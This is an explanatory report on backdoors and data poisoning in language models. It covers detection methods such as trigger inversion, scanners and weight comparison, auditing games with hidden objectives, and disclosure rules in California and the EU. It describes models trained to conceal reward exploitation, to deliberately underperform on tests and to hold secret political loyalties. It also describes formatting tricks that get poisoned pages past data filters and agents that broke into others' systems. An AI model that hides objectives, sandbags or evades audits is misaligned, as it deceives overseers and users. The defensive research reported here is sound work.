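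More recent studies suggest that a probe's usefulness depends on which internal signal it reads. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, again with known triggers. However, the features that detected a trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a signal that probes couldn't detect but that helped cause the behaviour.

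### What TrojAI found

The largest organised attempt to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. In each round, NIST released some example models to the competing teams and kept others on its own servers. The teams submitted detectors to identify which of the hidden models contained backdoors. The rounds began with image classifiers and later covered malware detectors and language models. The organisers released fewer examples over time, in some rounds only one clean and one poisoned model, to encourage detectors that would work on unfamiliar models.

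Some teams analysed a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. This was fast and worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison. Others used trigger inversion, which runs the model and works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Inversion took far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues judge that it was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

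Inversion is much harder with language models. An image classifier may have only a few possible outputs, so a detector can search for a small pattern that forces the model to produce each one. A language model selects from tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and its input can't be adjusted gradually, as a pixel's brightness can. In a separate contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, one family of search methods had a recall of only about 0.16, which Khilar notes was comparable to sampling sentences at random. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models an unsolved security challenge.

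TrojAI's main measure became AUC, which doesn't give a certifier the detection and false positive rates at a particular alarm threshold. The language model rounds were also easier than real cases in some respects. In one round, a backdoored model qualified only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The organisers also made all the models in these rounds by fine-tuning existing ones, and Reese and colleagues say having the original for comparison makes detection significantly easier. A tester looking for a backdoor planted during pre-training, as Hu and colleagues did, may have no clean original.

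The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. An image model whose training pictures show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that mistake. A detector that flags such a model has found a real fault, but a regulator couldn't take the alarm as proof of tampering.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid most of the search by extracting poisoned training data from the model itself. They found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words, then looks for strings that recur in the output.

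The scanner tests each recurring string $x$ as a possible trigger by placing it before ordinary prompts and calculating

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}},$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weightings. A low total is suspicious. The first term is low when the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the second when its answer becomes very predictable, and the third when its usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring strings and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

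One detection method detected 36 of 41 models (88%) trained to repeat a fixed phrase and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models trained to write insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

These are good results, though 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25% chance of flagging none of them. Even a 1% false positive rate would matter on a large public site. If 100 of 100,000 uploaded models had backdoors, the scanner would catch about 88 and raise roughly 1,000 false alarms. But these would be much easier to check than a data filter's false alarms, because the scanner names a suspected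 trigger that a person can quickly try out.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. This is true of the search, but they chose the final check to suit the backdoor. For backdoors that produce fixed phrases, the check measured how similar the model's answers became, and for those that produce insecure code, it counted security flaws. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to run a range of such checks, and might still leave out the one needed to detect its backdoor.

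The scanner is designed mainly for backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase, and some attacks don't use one. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) studied models that insert an attacker's content whenever they perform a certain kind of task, such as writing a verse. Methods that reconstruct a trigger phrase don't directly apply to these models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea, though not the complete scanner, on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor.

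Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a closed model can't use it. Zingg and colleagues list what those customers can do instead, mainly testing the model's answers, repeating published benchmarks and checking whether the provider has quietly substituted another model.

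Other researchers have tried different methods of recovering triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knew the bad action and wanted to learn what would trigger it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its trigger.

### Comparing a model with its original

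A hash can show that someone has changed a model, but a company that downloads a fine-tuned model expects it to differ from the original. The company needs to know whether any of the changes are suspicious.

Khilar subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because all fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect's score $s_t$ for a token with the average $m_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ in a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

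$$z_t = \frac{s_t - m_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

A token with a very high $z_t$ has changed far more than ordinary fine-tuning would explain. In the earlier example, the highest-ranked word was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. A version that classifies models as backdoored or clean flagged none of six clean models.

However, these models had only a few hundred million parameters. Khilar also trained backdoors specifically to evade the method. It then failed on all eight models, while the backdoors still worked every time. Other weight-based methods have performed worse on larger models. Khilar cites one whose AUC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion.

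Sun and colleagues compare the text that the fine-tuned model and the original write, rather than their weights. They give both models prompts from 141 task types and select the three on which the models' next-token predictions differ most. They then collect many answers to those tasks and look for words that the fine-tuned model keeps repeating and the original never uses. If at least 60% of the answers contain the same new content, they classify the fine-tuned model as poisoned.

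The method was tested on 216 poisoned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It detected poisoning better when the attack was more reliable, and it produced few false positives on clean models. The auditor doesn't need to know the task or the planted content, but the poisoned task has to be among the 141 tasks. Access to the models' internals didn't help identify the poisoned task, so the black-box method was enough here.

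All these comparisons assume that the original is clean. If both models inherited the same backdoor from pre-training, comparing them would not reveal it. Comparison with a trusted original is still very useful for detecting whether someone has altered a well-known free model, including by editing a few neurons.

### Auditing games

A human investigator can follow up odd clues that a fixed test would miss. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well this works. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it, then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

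*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send queries. Some of the evidence came from searching the training data, and some from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into features a person can recognise. Asking the model about its objective didn't work, but having it write the user's side of a conversation helped, because it had learned to hide the objective only when speaking as the assistant.

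The result fits Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument that black-box access alone is insufficient for rigorous audits. Queries can only show how a model responds to situations the auditor thinks to create. But one failed team is weak evidence, and the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the contest can't show which made the difference. In a later game, black-box access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

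Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark that anyone can repeat. It has 56 versions of a model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acts as the investigator and can question the model being tested and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right.

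The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many opening passages and had the model being tested continue them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the tested model's internals did worse overall than the best tools that used only its inputs and outputs, and one of them reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

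This seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, but the best black-box tools need control over the exact text the model receives, which ordinary chat customers don't have. The internal tools also helped in some cases. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. The investigator often misread useful evidence, so a more capable model than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind today's best, might get more out of the same tools.

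The investigator's success depended heavily on how developers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor who tried a tool only on the easiest group would badly overestimate how well it works.

The benchmark is also easier than a real audit because the investigator knows that something is wrong. The investigator would make ten guesses about a clean model too, so the success rate does not measure how often it would accuse an innocent developer.

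Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, did include clean models in their tests. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. With such users, the models encouraged these acts about 70% of the time. This behaviour is much narrower than the scheming that Banerjee and Aarne fear, since the models had no wider plan.

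Five standard black-box techniques found nothing unless the auditor knew who the politician was, and even then none succeeded more than 17% of the time. They produced no false positives on the three clean models. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the politician's name and the conditions, it brought out the behaviour more often, but the smallest clean model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. Having another language model read samples of the training data worked better, which is another reason to give auditors the data as well as the model. However, the method's precision fell as the poisoned examples became rarer.

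Kane and colleagues offer a way to test a suspicion without finding the trigger. They briefly train the suspect on obvious examples of the suspected behaviour but let only a small part of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more easily. They measure this with

$$R = \frac{\text{behaviour after changing a fraction of the weights}}{\text{behaviour after changing all of them}}.$$

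One openly available model with 35 billion parameters sometimes produces false claims to have run code. When 5% of the trainable weights could change, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the model wasn't known to have. The method also distinguished all five hidden faults that the ten coaxing techniques had missed.

The auditor still has to guess, at least roughly, what kind of behaviour to look for. Kane and colleagues successfully used related examples on seven AuditBench models. They selected these models because the planted behaviour was clear, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

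The main results measure different things, so the table is a guide to what each test assumed rather than a ranking.

| Test | Models | Successes | False positives | What the tester knew or had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes, Reese and colleagues | 40 language models | Average AUC of 93.5% | Included in AUC | The trigger |
| Scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 fixed phrases, 5 of 6 insecure-code backdoors | 0 of 13 in the fixed-phrase test | Type of behaviour, for the final check |
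| Weight comparison, Khilar | A few hundred million parameters | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Clean original and several clean fine-tuned models |
| AI investigator, Sheshadri and colleagues | 70 billion parameters | 35.5% of runs with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | Not part of the score | That the model had a hidden behaviour |
| Black-box audit, Lamerton and Roger | 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | 0%, or up to 17% with the politician's name | None on 3 clean models | At most, the politician's name |

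A certificate based on any of these tests should therefore name the kinds of backdoor the tester looked for. A laboratory could defend the claim "no fixed trigger phrase found by this scanner", but not the claim "free of backdoors".

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better tools may not solve the problem completely. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model's weights. Khilar explains that the proof for full access covers certain simple two-layer networks whose first layer is supposed to contain random numbers. The attacker instead chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Telling them from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

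The guarantee depends on that belief, just as most modern cryptography depends on similar ones. Other researchers have since extended such results to larger image-recognition networks. For one class of deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues removed the need for the hardness assumption, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor.

All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. A dishonest developer or someone who publishes a doctored checkpoint could do that. A person who posts poisoned web pages is seriously restricted by comparison, because they have to rely on the developer's normal training process to create the backdoor.

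Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that backdoors planted through training data are detectable in principle. To respond to a secret trigger, a model needs an internal procedure for recognising it. If the attacker uses poisoned examples, the model must be able to learn that procedure from them through ordinary training. A procedure that is cryptographically hard to learn can't be planted this way, and Kaneko argues that an auditor with the weights could reconstruct one that is easy enough to learn. The argument doesn't show whether an auditor would have the resources to do this for a model with a trillion parameters, but it means the impossibility proofs don't rule out finding the attacks that worry most developers.

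### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser later worked with another group on a way round the impossibility result, which is to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The method works when the correct answers follow a known mathematical rule. Suppose the correct answer $f(x)$ is a linear function of the input, so that for any $r$,

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r).$$

To get the answer for $x$ from a suspect model, a user picks a random $r$, asks for the answers to $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second from the first. Adding a suitable $r$ scrambles any trigger in $x$, so the model receives only inputs that look random. It answers nearly all of these correctly, because a model that often failed on random inputs would be easy to catch. The user gets the right answer without learning whether the model had a backdoor.

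The proof holds however cleverly the attacker hid the backdoor, but only for linear functions, polynomials and some other functions with a simple structure. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for writing a login page or summarising a contract, so the proof doesn't apply to a coding agent.

Reese and colleagues say that research of this kind influenced TrojAI's move into mitigation. In 2024 the programme ran rounds on repairing models, including one for language models. Since *Sleeper Agents*, researchers have also developed targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training instead of relying on prompts that set off the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this method improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger.

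A developer could treat every model to remove possible backdoors, without waiting for a detector to flag one. But Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that some of the backdoor may remain.

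## Does openness help defenders more than attackers?

When a developer publishes its data, weights and code, attackers can study them as easily as auditors can. Supporters of openness usually respond by pointing to open-source software. *AI security has to be built in the open*, a statement by the Open Secure AI Alliance (a Linux Foundation project), says that open source earned its place in the economy "not by being free, but by being observable", and argues that the same principle should now secure AI.

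With open-source software, programmers can read the source code and work out what it does, so somebody is likely to notice a hidden function eventually. Users can also build the program themselves and compare the result, bit by bit, with the version they downloaded. A developer who publishes harmless code but ships a different program therefore risks being caught quickly.

Even for software, the evidence is mixed. Serious flaws in open-source code have gone unnoticed for years. Zingg and colleagues cite a comparison that found no significant difference between open and closed software in the number or severity of vulnerabilities.

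### Why a published model differs from published code

Zingg and colleagues, four researchers at ETH Zurich, argued in October that neither part of the software argument carries over to language models.

People can't tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. They can read the training documents, but they can't predict how a document will change the model, and there are far too many documents to examine closely.

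Outsiders also can't reliably check a published dataset by retraining the model on it. Few could afford to retrain a large model, and because training doesn't repeat exactly, a mismatch wouldn't prove that the developer had used different data. A dishonest developer could therefore publish a clean dataset that it hadn't used, or hide a backdoor in the data it did use and blame an outsider.

"Fully open" models can also be trained on the output of closed models. Nvidia's post-training data for maths and coding, for example, consists largely of answers that other models generated. A model can inherit traits from the model that generated its training data, so a reader could study every published example and still not learn where a bias came from.

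Zingg and colleagues conclude that users of a fully open model must still trust its developer. That seems right, but most people considering an open model are comparing it with a closed one, which requires much more trust in its developer. Users of a closed model can't even be sure that the company is serving the model it advertised. In Zingg and colleagues' comparison, users of an open model have every check available for a closed one, plus hashes, code review, searches of the data, tests on the weights and partial retraining, and a dishonest developer has to get past all of these.

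Partial retraining is the most promising reply to the point about rebuilding. Donaghy and colleagues have already made each training step exactly repeatable for a model with 1.61 billion parameters, but training this way cost about five times as much as training with optimised standard software. Partly for this reason, they used about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and their model scores lower on standard tests. They also overstate what an auditor can learn when they say the auditor can be certain which biases may be present in a model trained this way. Getting the same result from retraining doesn't show that the data is clean.

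### Four kinds of attacker

Zingg and colleagues consider four adversaries. They say open source can help against the software equivalent of each one, but that the same isn't true for language models.

| Attacker | How openness helps defenders | How openness helps the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who misuses the finished model or hides instructions in what it reads | Researchers can look for weaknesses in the weights | The attacker can do the same, and can remove safeguards by further training |
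| An outsider who publishes poisoned pages or a doctored copy of the model | Anyone can search the data and compare copies with the official hash | The attacker can test poison against the developer's filters, and has weights to doctor |
| A dishonest employee | Outsiders can review the data and code | The employee gains little, having inside access already |
| A dishonest developer | The developer must hide the attack in published material and can't secretly replace a model that users run themselves | Users may trust the developer more than they should |

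Openness gives the last two attackers little extra help, because they already have most of what the developer would publish, so the security trade-off mainly concerns outsiders.

Openness helps defenders most when the attack is in ordinary code. Someone who read only the dataset would miss an attack that reorders the examples, but a reviewer could notice a strange sorting rule in the code that loads them.

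Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a hash of its dataset, then let a public source of random numbers choose which documents to use and in what order. If the random numbers selected half the documents, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned ones in training would have to plant about 500, giving reviewers more to find. Reviewers would still need evidence that the developer had followed the random choice.

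Some models also come with code that runs on the user's computer when the model is loaded. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied this practice on five model-sharing platforms. Reviewers can read the code and flag anything malicious, so the comparison with software holds here.

### How much an attacker gains from knowing the filters

If a developer publishes the filters that clean its training data, attackers can design poisoned data to get past them. Zingg and colleagues are particularly concerned about this because filtering is one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer releases a model's weights. Computer security specialists have long warned against "security by obscurity", or relying on attackers not to know how a defence works. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) notes that sceptics of transparency in AI worry about system security as well as trade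 secrets, privacy and national defence.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) filled web pages with computer-generated text that made no sense overall and ran the pages through copies of the filters behind several public datasets. One small change in formatting raised the share that survived FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. An attacker would need about 1,500 pages to get 250 past those filters without the change, and about 270 with it. Pages are easy to produce, so keeping these filters secret would barely have slowed the attacker.

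A stricter set of filters, which included a trained quality classifier, stopped all of these pages. A different formatting change then let 4.4% through, but it also cut the share that survived FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 0.3%. An attacker facing the stricter set would therefore benefit from knowing which filters the developer used. Secrecy seems to help most when the filters are already good. A developer could publish its data and keep its filters private, though attackers might still learn something about the filters from the documents that survived.

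Keeping a filter secret also doesn't help when the filter doesn't check for the fault it needs to catch. Poison Fountain is a public service that generates deliberately faulty text and code for AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues found errors in about two-thirds of its code samples, such as broken logic or misused software functions. Yet 93.6% of its code passed a standard set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

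### What outsiders have found in open data

Outsiders have used open data to find deliberately planted material, though in small amounts. Zhang and colleagues took websites that Reddit users had said were serving such material and searched for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. In the crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 distinct documents from three of the sites. Fourteen came from Poison Fountain and the rest from "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless generated pages to waste their time.

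The researchers also scanned more than 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one tarpit page. Its timestamp matched that of the copy in Common Crawl to the second. This is good evidence that deliberately generated junk can reach a released training dataset, but nobody has shown that it changed a model. They couldn't run the same check on commercial crawlers because the operators don't publish what they fetch or keep.

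The match was possible because Common Crawl had kept a dated copy. Some developers, because of copyright or storage costs, publish only a list of web addresses, which becomes less reliable as evidence over time. An attacker can restore the clean version of a page after the crawler has left, so an auditor who visits later finds nothing wrong. Someone can also replace a harmless page after training, which could make an innocent developer look careless. Other pages disappear. With a hash, the auditor could tell that a page had changed but couldn't recover the original. A link to a dated copy in an archive is much better, as long as the archive keeps it.

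Researchers have also searched for propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports on the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites. By November 2025, Common Crawl held roughly 40,000 of the network's English-language pages, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab says training data "has already been compromised", a stronger claim than its evidence on the network supports. Developers filter Common Crawl before training, and most of the Pravda pages were too recent to have been used to train the model DFRLab tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

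Meta's model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta had published the model's weights but not its training data, so DFRLab couldn't search the data for the pages directly.

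Searching by source can also produce false alarms. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion documents from Common Crawl for 306 domains linked to the Pravda network. He then searched Nemotron, Nvidia's curated dataset, and found 21,998 matching documents in its high-quality section, or 30 per million, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality section. However, he estimated that only 2.68% of the matching documents he had identified were "hardcore propaganda". If that share held in Nemotron's high-quality section, it would contain about 590 such documents. The search may also have picked up ordinary journalism, because established newspapers in Slovakia and Ukraine have "Pravda" in their names, and two-thirds of his Common Crawl matches were in Slovak or Ukrainian.

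All of these searches began with a list of suspect sources. None found poison from an unsuspected source, which is what a careful attacker would use. So far, open data has mainly let people check tips quickly. That is still useful, and such checks are getting easier. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an effort to index FineWeb so that people can search it for harmful content. It notes that a 2021 study covered only 1% of Common Crawl's files because of hardware limits.

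Tips can also prevent poisoning. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) explains that the developers of TildeOpen, an open model, excluded the Pravda network's domains from their training data after a French government agency exposed the network in 2024. A closed developer could have excluded the same domains, but outsiders would have had trouble confirming it.

### Repairing a model after someone finds the fault

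A software patch usually changes a few lines of code and reaches users through an app store or automatic update. Models are much harder to repair. Developers can fine-tune a model or try to make it "unlearn" a behaviour, but Zingg and colleagues warn that these methods are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault better. They consider retraining from scratch the only way to be certain the fault is gone. DFRLab makes the same point about propaganda. A developer can block a site that a chatbot finds through web search, but propaganda in the training data is harder to remove.

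Open models are especially hard to update. People run them on their own machines and may never hear about a problem, and a new version may not work with their modifications. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, adds in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that developers can't recall weights once they have released them. It argues that policymakers shouldn't simply apply the case for open-source software to such models.

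This objection is stronger for misuse than for poisoning. Someone who uses a model to harm other people has no reason to install a safer version. When a company's coding agent contains a backdoor, the company is the victim and has a strong reason to update, so the main difficulty is making sure the company hears about the backdoor.

Full openness also lets people other than the original developer make the repair. Donaghy and colleagues published their pre-training data and a checkpoint for every 100 training steps. If someone found poison that had entered in the last tenth of the run, a university could return to an earlier checkpoint, remove the poison from the data and repeat the rest of the training. On the 48 processors used for the original run, that would take about three days. It would cost far more for a leading commercial model, but a government or rival company might be able to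 pay. If the developer had published only the weights, users would depend on it for the repair, even if it had planted the poison itself.

### Research, deterrence and confidential access

Research on open models can protect people who never use them. Graf and colleagues were able to measure how much poison survives filtering because the filters for Dolma 3 were public. The interviewee in IBM's *Trustworthy AI*, an interview about Ai2's open models, says researchers already use published checkpoints to study how models develop during training. Zingg and colleagues accept that much of what people know about weaknesses in closed models came from experiments on open ones.

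*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the related argument that releasing weights lets many more people evaluate a model, but concedes that outsiders can't reproduce the training without the data and code. These are good reasons to want some fully open models, but researchers can learn a great deal from a few, so the case for making every developer publish everything is weaker.

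Another argument is that openness deters wrongdoing. Zingg and colleagues doubt that it deters much while detection is so poor, and they fear that it may give users a false sense of security. But a dataset that remains public can be searched again as methods improve. If the chance of discovery were only 5% a year, it would reach

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

over ten years. That might worry a company that expects to exist in ten years' time, though it wouldn't protect the model's first users.

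Confidential access for an auditor is a compromise. Zingg and colleagues describe a closed developer that gives a government or outside auditor access to its data, code and weights, and permits unannounced checks on which model it is serving. Attackers wouldn't see the filters. The developer could also use licensed data that it isn't allowed to publish, and would face less risk of copyright lawsuits, which have already led some developers to release less data.

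The disadvantage is that fewer people would examine the data. The auditor would also need proof that the data it inspected was used to train the model, or its approval might inspire more trust than it deserved. Because all the searches described above relied on tips, the auditor would do better if it accepted requests from outside researchers. Someone who found a poisoned website could then ask whether a company's data included its pages, without seeing the rest of the data.

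### An experiment that could settle the question

Zingg and colleagues want researchers to measure separately how much risk comes from publishing weights, data and code. The benefits also need to be measured separately. Marks and colleagues' auditing game couldn't separate the value of the training data from that of the weights.

A better contest would vary only the auditors' access to the training data. An independent group would prepare dozens of models, some clean and some poisoned. It would randomly assign auditors to receive the weights alone, the weights with a summary of the training data like the one European law requires, or the weights with the full dataset. Auditors would all have the same tools, time and computing power. The group would count the backdoors they found and the clean models they wrongly flagged as poisoned.

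Suppose auditors with only the weights found 30% of the backdoors and those with the full data found 60%. By the usual statistical standards, the contest would need about 42 audits of poisoned models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Paying human experts for so many audits would be expensive, but AI investigators could do most of them.

For some of the poisoned models, the organisers should remove the poison from the training dataset before sharing it. This would test Zingg and colleagues' central claim, that a dishonest developer can publish clean data it didn't use. If the auditors with those datasets became more confident that the models were safe, openness would be harmful.

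A second contest would test how much the filtering code helps attackers. Half the attackers would receive the code, and the organisers would compare how much of each group's poison survived and whether it worked. If access to data doubled the detection rate and the code barely helped attackers, there would be a strong case for publishing both. If the code helped attackers a great deal, developers would do better to publish the data and show the filters only to auditors.

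## Do developers follow the rules, and does compulsion matter?

A company can publish the training data summary that European law requires but leave most of it vague, or complete every field honestly and still have trained its model on poisoned data. Publishing the summary, completing it well and ending up with fewer compromised models are therefore separate outcomes, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others. Publication is the easiest to study because anyone can look for the summary on a company's website.

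### Disclosure in California

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have posted the training data statements that California's AB 2013 has required since January. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares them. OpenAI's is short and sorts its data into broad groups, such as public data, data from partners and synthetic data. Google uses one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic's is the most detailed and tries to cover every item in the law. Shen and colleagues found none of the three specific enough to guarantee that personal data and copyright are protected, or to change how models are trained. A security researcher who had found a poisoned page would learn little more from OpenAI's statement than that the company uses public data.

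These companies may still be obeying the law. Before the bill passed, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", after companies objected that the bill did too little to protect trade secrets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic closely follow the final wording.

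xAI has also posted a statement, but it went to federal court to block the law. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the arguments. xAI says that the law is too vague, forces the company to speak, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. California replies that the statements are factual information about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The state also says that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

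On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. A federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so companies still have to publish. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the main constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins.

The case could affect any later attempt to make companies describe their checks for poisoning. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A company told to publish its filtering methods could argue, as xAI did, that disclosure would help rivals, and add that it would also help attackers. The company would find it much harder to object to being asked whether it had checked its data at all.

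### European summaries before and after enforcement

The European Union provides something close to a natural experiment. Developers of new models have had to publish summaries since August 2025, but until 2 August 2026 the Commission could not punish those who didn't.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found five summaries by 12 January, none from a major company. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 by the first week of enforcement. The lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the three researchers behind the January count work. Its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80.

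The threat of fines probably explains most of this increase. In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but its later list includes DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. Even xAI, which is fighting California's less detailed requirement in court, has published European summaries for two of its models. Some of the rise came from the many new models that companies released during these months. The researchers may also have become better at finding the summaries, which companies often publish in obscure places. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page, away from the rest of its model documentation.

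Coverage has grown much less than the number of published summaries. In August the lab thought about 20 models lacked a required summary, so companies had published roughly two-thirds of those due. It now lists 46 missing summaries, so the share is about the same. The true share is probably a little lower, because the 80 published summaries include several for older Microsoft models that don't need one until August 2027. However, the list of missing summaries is preliminary, and a company can sometimes argue that one summary covers several closely related models.

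The AI Accountability Lab also grades the summaries, using 242 measures. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it. Of the 64 summaries graded so far, 27 received D+ or lower for usefulness. No summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scored above C+ on either scale. The summary for GPT-5.5, which is typical of the large companies, scored 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness, mainly because OpenAI gave general answers where the template encourages detail.

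The researchers who gave these grades want more disclosure, and the Commission hasn't said that a C amounts to a breach. But they also gave top marks to the French company Pleias and the Swiss group behind Apertus, so it is possible to complete the template. The large companies have far more staff to do the work, though they presumably also have stronger reasons to keep their sources secret.

The missing details are also the ones that would help most after an attack. In August, most companies said they had used Common Crawl but not which of its dated versions. None named the websites it had crawled, although the template asks for domains, and some left out the names of their crawlers. Without the domain and the dates, customers couldn't judge whether a model might have been trained on the altered tutorial in the earlier example.

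Vague verbs cause a similar problem. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter out illegal content. If a company described its poisoning checks that way, outsiders could not tell whether it had run any.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, whose duties include adequate cybersecurity. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects of the requests.

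*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that Brussels sent its first AI Act letters to more than 30 recipients. It says one set of questions was aimed especially at companies that had published no summary or had stayed away from voluntary talks. A company that gives a misleading answer risks the same maximum fine as one that publishes no summary.

The Commission has also made threats. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

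The best-documented requests concern agents that broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the office wrote to the two companies after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Voluntary disclosure thus fell short even after incidents that made headlines around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, so it is uncertain whether compulsion will do better.

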